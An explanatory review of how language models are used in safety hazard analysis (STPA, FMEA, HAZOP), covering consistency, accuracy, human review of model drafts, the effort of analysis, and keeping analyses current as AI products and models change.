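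The researchers repeated their analyses three times with different random seeds. For an automatic emergency brake, the results were:

| Model | Unsafe control actions (mean) | Standard deviation | Agreement on themes (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 152 | 4.0 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 112 | 0 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 6.1 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 4.6 | 0.76 |

Each model listed about the same number of hazards in every run, but the longest analysis was almost three times as long as the shortest. The kappa values measure agreement on which of 29 general themes appeared in each run, so two runs could agree well and still list different hazards. Even identical lists wouldn't prove quality, because they could all omit the same hazards.

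The study reports another kappa, of 0.39 over 270 judgements, for agreement between a keyword search and a GPT-4o judge on whether an analysis covered one of the 29 themes. The keyword search once credited an analysis of a brake with covering a rule about checking reports before export, because a passage on lane markings contained the phrases "failures were reported" and "prior to release". Neither method checks whether a hazard is real, so the kappa does not measure agreement between two assessors of the hazards. No safety engineer has scored the analyses, and the researchers call this the most important validation still outstanding.

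### Why one prompt is not enough

Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* explains what goes wrong when an engineer just asks a chatbot for hazards. The answers vary in structure, nobody can trace them back to the inputs, and reviewing them systematically is difficult. The German research institute has built an assistant that works in three phases instead:

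1. The engineer describes the system, the tool derives requirements from the description, and the engineer corrects them.
2. The tool proposes hazards under categories from safety standards, and the engineer removes duplicates and irrelevant entries.
3. The tool suggests ratings for severity, exposure, probability and avoidability, and calculates a safety integrity level.

The first phase is probably the most valuable, since a mistake in the description would affect everything after it. The third phase is the riskiest if SAFARI's results carry over, because the models did badly on ratings.

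A conference abstract with nearly the same title, *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, reports a trial of this approach on a limited case of people and machines sharing a manufacturing task. The hazards it identified were better than those from an off-the-shelf model, and experts spent less effort than in traditional workshops, but the list was less complete than one made by experts alone. The abstract gives no figures, so a company can't tell how much completeness it would lose or how much effort it would save.

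Detailed instructions seem to help. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* used 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented safety standards. With 21 task-specific rules in the prompt, 80% of the requests got fully safe answers, compared with 10% without them. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference.

### How many entries are right

Published accuracy figures vary widely. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports 70% to 90% accuracy for FMEAs that a model generated from diagrams, with much worse output when the diagrams were poor. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid, so a reviewer would have to read three to five scenarios, on average, to find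 a valid one.

The studies used different tasks and different definitions of a right answer, so the figures don't show that models are better at FMEA than at HAZOP. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and found recurring complaints, including generic entries, duplicates and missed rare hazards. It also warns that public examples may have been in the models' training data. Emergency brakes and infusion pumps, two of the systems in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, are common teaching examples, so results on them may partly reflect memorisation.

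### Trials with and without a model

For a company, the useful comparison is between engineers working with a model and similar engineers working without one. The clearest published result of this kind comes from *Harnessing the power of ChatGPT to promote Construction Hazard Prevention through Design* (Uddin, Albert and Tamanna, 2024), in which 162 engineering students were randomly assigned to look for construction hazards with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT identified about 40% more. Experienced engineers might gain less, because they already know more about building sites than students do.

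The nearest equivalent in machine learning is Nahar and colleagues' experiment, in which vivid stories from a model led practitioners to list more harms but spend much more time.

No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have had professional safety engineers analyze the same system with and without a language model. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* comes fairly close. Three medical physicists and three software developers each used a model of their choice to look for failure modes that earlier FMEAs of a radiotherapy planning tool had missed. The design suits a hospital that wants a longer list of failure modes, but it can't separate the models' contribution from the effect of six knowledgeable people looking again. At other hospitals, a second look had added hazards without any model.

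Language models may make hazard analysis faster but its results less varied. Garcia et al. (2026) had students write software requirements, a related task, and using a model cut the average time from 12 minutes to 6. But the requirements were more generic, and different students wrote similar ones. If the same happened in hazard analysis, two teams using the same model would agree more closely but find fewer hazards in total.

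### Reviewing a draft or starting from a blank page

Most proposals rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Rejecting a plausible hazard, or adding one missing from the draft, takes more effort than correcting a label.

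Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that omissions are the greater danger. A reviewer who starts from a model's draft tends to think in its categories and spend the available time checking what it contains. A reviewer who does think of a new hazard may drop it because the model didn't mention it. Managers who have seen a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the whole analysis. Siddique guesses that checking the draft takes 60% to 70% of a reviewer's effort. The paper doesn't test its theory in a trial, but each step is plausible.

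Even a careful person and a good model can overlook the same hazards. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that if a person finds 80% of hazards and a model finds 70%, together they miss only 6%, which is 30% of the 20% the person misses. This assumes that the model also finds 70% of the hazards the person misses. If it finds only half of those, the pair misses 10%, and if it finds none, the pair misses 20%, the same as the person alone. The assumption is doubtful because models learn from what engineers have written, and a hazard that isn't in any handbook or accident report is hard for both to find.

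Changing the order of work could reduce some of these problems. Siddique suggests that people list hazards themselves and then ask the model what is missing, or that people and the model work separately and somebody merges the results. Either way, the model can't narrow people's first search. However, whoever merges the lists still has to read the model's entries and may still doubt a hazard that only a colleague listed.

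Having people list hazards before the model does gives up some of the speed, but it makes the model's mistakes much less harmful. A wrong suggestion wastes a few minutes of reading, and an omission does no harm if people have already listed the hazard. This order also leaves a record of what the people and the model each contributed. A company that noted which of the model's additions led to a design change would soon know whether reading them was worthwhile.

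## Effort, scale and repeated analysis as models change

Even if a language model drafts the entries, people have to judge them, and their time is the main resource a hazard analysis uses. Some of the best records of that time come from the oil and gas industry. *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops* (Turner, 2018), written by an employee of the engineering contractor Wood, reports how long three workshops on offshore equipment took.

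In the workshop with the most detailed timing, 14 people spent just over 13 working hours on a HAZOP of 13 drawings. They wrote 201 entries, of which 104 were new, fully developed hazards. The rest partly or wholly repeated earlier entries, or recorded that there was no hazard. The workshop took about 185 person-hours, or 1.8 for each new hazard.

| System | Method | People | Time | Source and basis |
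|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore platforms, 71 drawings | HAZOP | 12 full-time, 15 part-time | 58 hours; about 700 person-hours for the full-time members | Turner, start and finish times |
| Unmanned platform, 13 drawings | HAZOP | 14 | 13 hours; 185 person-hours | Turner, every entry timed |
| Undersea emergency equipment | HAZID | 18 or 19 | 15.5 hours; about 290 person-hours | Turner, timed |
| Equipment for a land vehicle | HAZOP and checklists | Two rival contractors | 344 and 350 hours | Caseley and colleagues, reported hours |
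| Model boat | FMVEA, CHASSIS, STPA-Sec | Study by four researchers | 55, 82.5 and 105 hours | Torkildson and colleagues, reported hours |
| Antibiotics in a hospital | FMEA | 7 per team | 6 hours; 42 person-hours | Shebl, scheduled meetings |
| Warfarin service | HFMEA, SWIFT | 5 per group | 6 and 2 hours; 30 and 10 person-hours | Potts and colleagues, scheduled meetings |
| One part of a text-to-image system | FMEA or STPA | 1, with feedback from 3 | 10 to 12 hours | Rismani and colleagues, analyst's estimate |
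| Collision avoidance in a car | STPA | 2 | Three weeks, part-time | Sulaman and colleagues, analysts' estimate |
| Google service | STPA | 2 | Five months, part-time | Mylius, who advocates STPA |

Only the text-to-image system is known to use machine learning. The 10 to 12 hours reported for it don't include the workshops with artists or the eight one-hour interviews that supplied the information. The estimate for collision avoidance in *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA* (Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues, 2014) applies only if a detailed diagram of the system already exists. Machine-learning practitioners expected drawing such a diagram to be one of the hardest parts of STPA.

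Most of the variation in the table comes from the number of people involved and the size of the system. An analysis by one person takes much less effort than one by a group of 14, but the hospital studies found that different people notice different hazards.

Meetings are also only part of the work. The US Department of Energy, or DOE (2004), gives planning estimates for chemical processes in a handbook that it reaffirmed in 2022. The figures are from guidelines published in 1992 and are not measurements:

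| Method | Small system: analysis | Small system: write-up | Complex process: analysis | Complex process: write-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | 1–3 days | 1–3 days | 1–3 weeks | 2–4 weeks |
| HAZOP | 1–3 days | 2–6 days | 1–4 weeks | 2–6 weeks |
| Fault tree | 5–10 days | 3–5 days | 3–7 weeks | 3–5 weeks |

For HAZOP, the write-up takes longer than the meetings, although DOE notes that experienced scribes who use software during the sessions may finish sooner. Preparation adds between a few hours and six days.

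### How the work grows

An FMEA grows with the number of components multiplied by the number of ways each can fail. DOE expects a team to cover two to four pieces of equipment an hour, and to go faster when several pieces do the same job. At that rate, a plant with 60 different pieces would need 15 to 30 hours of meetings.

The work in an STPA grows with the number of control actions, because the analyst considers four ways in which each could be unsafe. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) also count four types of loss scenario for each unsafe control action. A small system with five components and 20 control actions could then have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, which they consider very laborious to produce and maintain.

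Each control action adds at most 16 scenarios, so doubling the number of control actions doubles the work. This growth is linear, although it has been described as potentially exponential. The number of control actions can grow faster than the number of components, because 10 components have at most 90 one-way links between them, while 20 have at most 380.

Real analyses may stay well below the maximum. The 14 commands in the collision avoidance system could have produced 224 loss scenarios by this rule, but the analysts listed about 75 causes.

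A product with 40 control actions would have 160 slots to consider, which would take one analyst about 27 hours at ten minutes each. If every slot were unsafe in four ways, the resulting 640 loss scenarios would take another 107 hours at the same pace.

Ten minutes per slot is probably optimistic. The text-to-image analyst covered 13 control actions, or 52 slots, in 30 to 36 hours, including time spent on the earlier steps and the safety requirements. That is 35 to 42 minutes per slot. At that pace, the 160 slots would take 92 to 111 hours.

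Neither the collision avoidance comparison nor the experiment by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found that STPA takes less work than FMEA, although people who developed STPA have argued that it does. According to Sulaman and colleagues, the argument is that an FMEA starts from every possible failure, while an STPA analyst considers only causes that lead to a hazard and can stop once there is an effective remedy.

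The number of possible combinations of causes in a fault tree grows much faster than the number of causes. Twenty basic events can form 1,140 groups of three, and 40 can form 9,880. Most combinations don't produce the top event, and software can pick out those that do, but analysts still have to describe the consequences of each one. Every top event also needs its own tree. DOE therefore considers fault trees inefficient for finding hazards, and reports that analysts mostly use them to study hazards that another method has found.

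### Why an analysis goes out of date

The US process safety rule, as DOE explains it, requires companies to update their hazard analyses at least every five years. A chemical plant may still have most of the same pipes after that time, but a team building an AI agent may retrain the model within a month, edit its prompt in an afternoon and give it a new tool the following week. If the model comes from another company, that company can also replace it.

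If the product with 40 control actions had a new release every two weeks, reviewing all 160 slots each time would take about 690 hours a year, not counting work on loss scenarios. Few teams would do that, so most would either update part of the analysis or let it become outdated.

*Combining STPA and BDD for Safety Analysis and Verification in Agile Development* (2018) describes FMEA and fault trees as difficult to apply in agile development, where teams build software in short rounds. The usual reason is that these methods start from a complete design, while agile teams plan only a little in advance. STPA can start from a rough architecture. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because Sulaman and colleagues describe FMEA as a method for early design too, and Torc's version of FMEA analyses the training process before the model is finished.

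### Reopening only the affected entries

A team can limit the work by recording what each entry depends on. For the invented car with automatic braking, the procedure could look like this:

1. **Record the assumptions.** The wiper scenario depends on the rule about ten frames in a row, the camera's 15 frames a second and the speed of the wiper.
2. **Decide which changes reopen the entry, and who has to report them.** A camera with 30 frames a second would reopen the wiper scenario. It might even remove the hazard, because ten frames would then fit between two passes of the wiper.
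3. **Follow the links.** When something changes, the team reviews the control actions, feedback and safeguards connected to it.
4. **Look for new links.** A new control action needs a full analysis, because no existing entry covers it.
5. **Monitor the assumptions.** The car could log how often the frame count returns to zero while a pedestrian is still in view. A rise would reopen the entry.
6. **Repeat the whole analysis** at fixed intervals, and after any change too large to confine.

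The second step takes the most thought for a product built on a language model, because different changes undermine different entries:

| Change | Assumption at risk | Entries to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New training data | The model copes with certain conditions | Those that mention the conditions |
| Edited prompt | An instruction keeps the model from doing something | Those that rely on the instruction as a safeguard |
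| New tool | The model can't affect some part of the world | New control actions, and anything the tool can change |
| New group of users | People understand the product's limits | Losses, severity and misuse |
| New model | Almost anything about what the model can or can't do | Probably all entries that involve its output |

If a new tool adds two control actions to the product with 40 and changes the feedback for five others, the team has to review 28 slots, which takes under five hours at ten minutes each. With 24 such updates and two complete reviews a year, the total is about 165 hours instead of 690. The saving disappears if most releases contain a new model.

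Mylius argues that an analysis is easier to update with STPA's control structure than with a written description, because the analyst can see which control actions a change affects. He also expects companies to reuse parts of an analysis for other threats and products. Both claims are plausible, but he hasn't tested them.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues have written software that stores the links. Each loss, hazard, unsafe control action and scenario is a Python object with references to related ones, so a team can keep the analysis under version control with its code. In one example, developers cannot create a component without linking it to a safety responsibility. That would make it harder to add a component without anyone considering its safety, though a hurried developer could link it to any responsibility. The researchers set out to test how well a language model fills in the analysis,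 not whether the links save time when a system changes.

Some systems also change their own behaviour while they are running. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* adds a step to STPA in which the analyst classifies these adaptations. It suggests a trial to compare the effort and findings with those of ordinary STPA, but does not carry one out.

### STPA in three-week sprints

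The most direct evidence on repeated analysis comes from a student project. In *An Exploratory Study on Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems*, Wang, Ramadani and Wagner (2017) followed 14 students at the University of Stuttgart who spent a year building a smart home, including a coffee machine, a smoke alarm and automatic parking. The paper doesn't describe any machine learning. The students used Scrum, a form of agile development organised in short sprints, which here lasted three weeks.

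After five ordinary sprints, the team added STPA and went through it twice in each sprint. A safety expert, who was also one of the researchers, did the analysis:

| | Sprint 6 | Sprint 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Software hazards found | 6 | 10 |
| Hazards mitigated | 3 | 6 |
| Safety requirements written | 15 | 24 |
| Safety requirements accepted | 14 | 23 |

The developers accepted nearly all the requirements, which suggests that the analysis was specific enough to use. They rated the process slightly less agile than ordinary Scrum on most points, and gave it a strongly negative rating for the timing of planning. Safety requirements sometimes arrived after design and testing had begun. Some developers also prioritized new features, and the safety expert worked in a different room.

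Wang and colleagues responded by training a member of the development team as an internal safety expert. They also added a weekly safety meeting and a planning meeting a week before each sprint. Each safety requirement had a test in a "given, when, then" format. For the invented car, a test might be "given heavy rain and a fast wiper, when a pedestrian steps out, then the car brakes in time."

The changes didn't help at first. The team wrote fewer safety requirements in sprint 10 than in sprint 7, because the internal expert was still learning STPA and the team completed it only once. The number rose again in sprint 11. Wang and colleagues conclude that the revised process was better for safety, but each sprint also added different features, which could change the number of hazards even if the quality of the analysis stayed the same. They don't report how many hours the STPA took, and nobody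 checked whether the repeated analyses caught the hazards that new features introduced.

The researchers discussed the results with two people at EPLAN, a German company. Its teams already held technical meetings before planning a sprint, and also had trouble with requirements that didn't concern features. Three weeks is also a long time for a team that releases software every day. No published study seems to have measured how much effort such a team spends, or how many hazards it misses, when it updates its hazard analysis with each release.

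### Testing and retraining a drone

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) makes repeated analysis part of the method. It is for systems trained by reinforcement learning, where an analyst can't see how the network chooses its actions. The analyst divides a mission into phases, looks for unsafe actions in each and tests them in simulation under disturbances such as wind. The results lead to limits on use or to further training, and then the analysis starts again.

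The researchers tried it on a simulated delivery drone. They trained the drone on the whole mission but tested it separately on flying around a tree, apparently with 20 flights at each wind speed:

| Wind (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

All 20 flights without wind succeeded, but the drone still came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres the safety requirement allowed. This was the most useful finding, and a test that counted only successful flights would have missed it. It was found because the analysis had listed flying too close as a separate hazard.

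Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in its training. This conclusion is hard to accept because the drone broke their own distance rule in still air. One failure in 20 flights is also consistent with a true failure rate of almost 25%.

They then added training in increasingly strong wind, with 3 million steps at each level, and a penalty for flying too close. The original training had taken 20 million steps. The paper doesn't present the results of the retraining, so there is no evidence yet that it removed the hazards or avoided creating new ones.

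Repeating the tests could also require a lot of computing. The paper lists eight kinds of disturbance, including sensor noise, delays and fog. Five settings for each would give 390,625 combinations, and 20 flights per combination would make almost 8 million flights. The researchers acknowledge that the tests are computationally demanding and that even systematic tests may miss rare cases.

### Interactions that a partial update misses

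A partial update relies on the links drawn in the original analysis, so it can miss an interaction that nobody had thought of. When the designers of the invented car added the ten-frame rule, a team following the links would have reopened the entries on the controller and the detector. It would have had no reason to look at the wiper, because the wiper neither controls the brakes nor sends them information. Even a change as small as this single rule can create an interaction that a partial update misses.

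The best reply to this objection is to test the whole system. A simulation in which a pedestrian steps out in heavy rain would reveal the late braking even if nobody had linked the wiper to the controller. The test has to specify only the conditions and the dangerous outcome, and a team can run it automatically before every release, but somebody still has to think of testing in heavy rain.

Periodic complete reviews give people another chance to notice missing links, especially if some of the reviewers didn't work on the earlier version. Monitoring can also reveal an interaction that both the analysis and the tests missed, although the first sign of a problem with a brake may be an injury.

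Defenders of partial updates can also point out that many teams would otherwise make no update, as happened with some of the NHS safety cases. A partial update is better than none, provided the team doesn't present it as a new analysis of the whole system.

A company could measure what its partial updates to a hazard analysis miss. After ten updates, it could ask people who had not worked on them to analyse the current version of the system from scratch, then count the serious hazards that only this group found and that arose from the changes those updates covered. If there were several, the company would need complete reviews more often.
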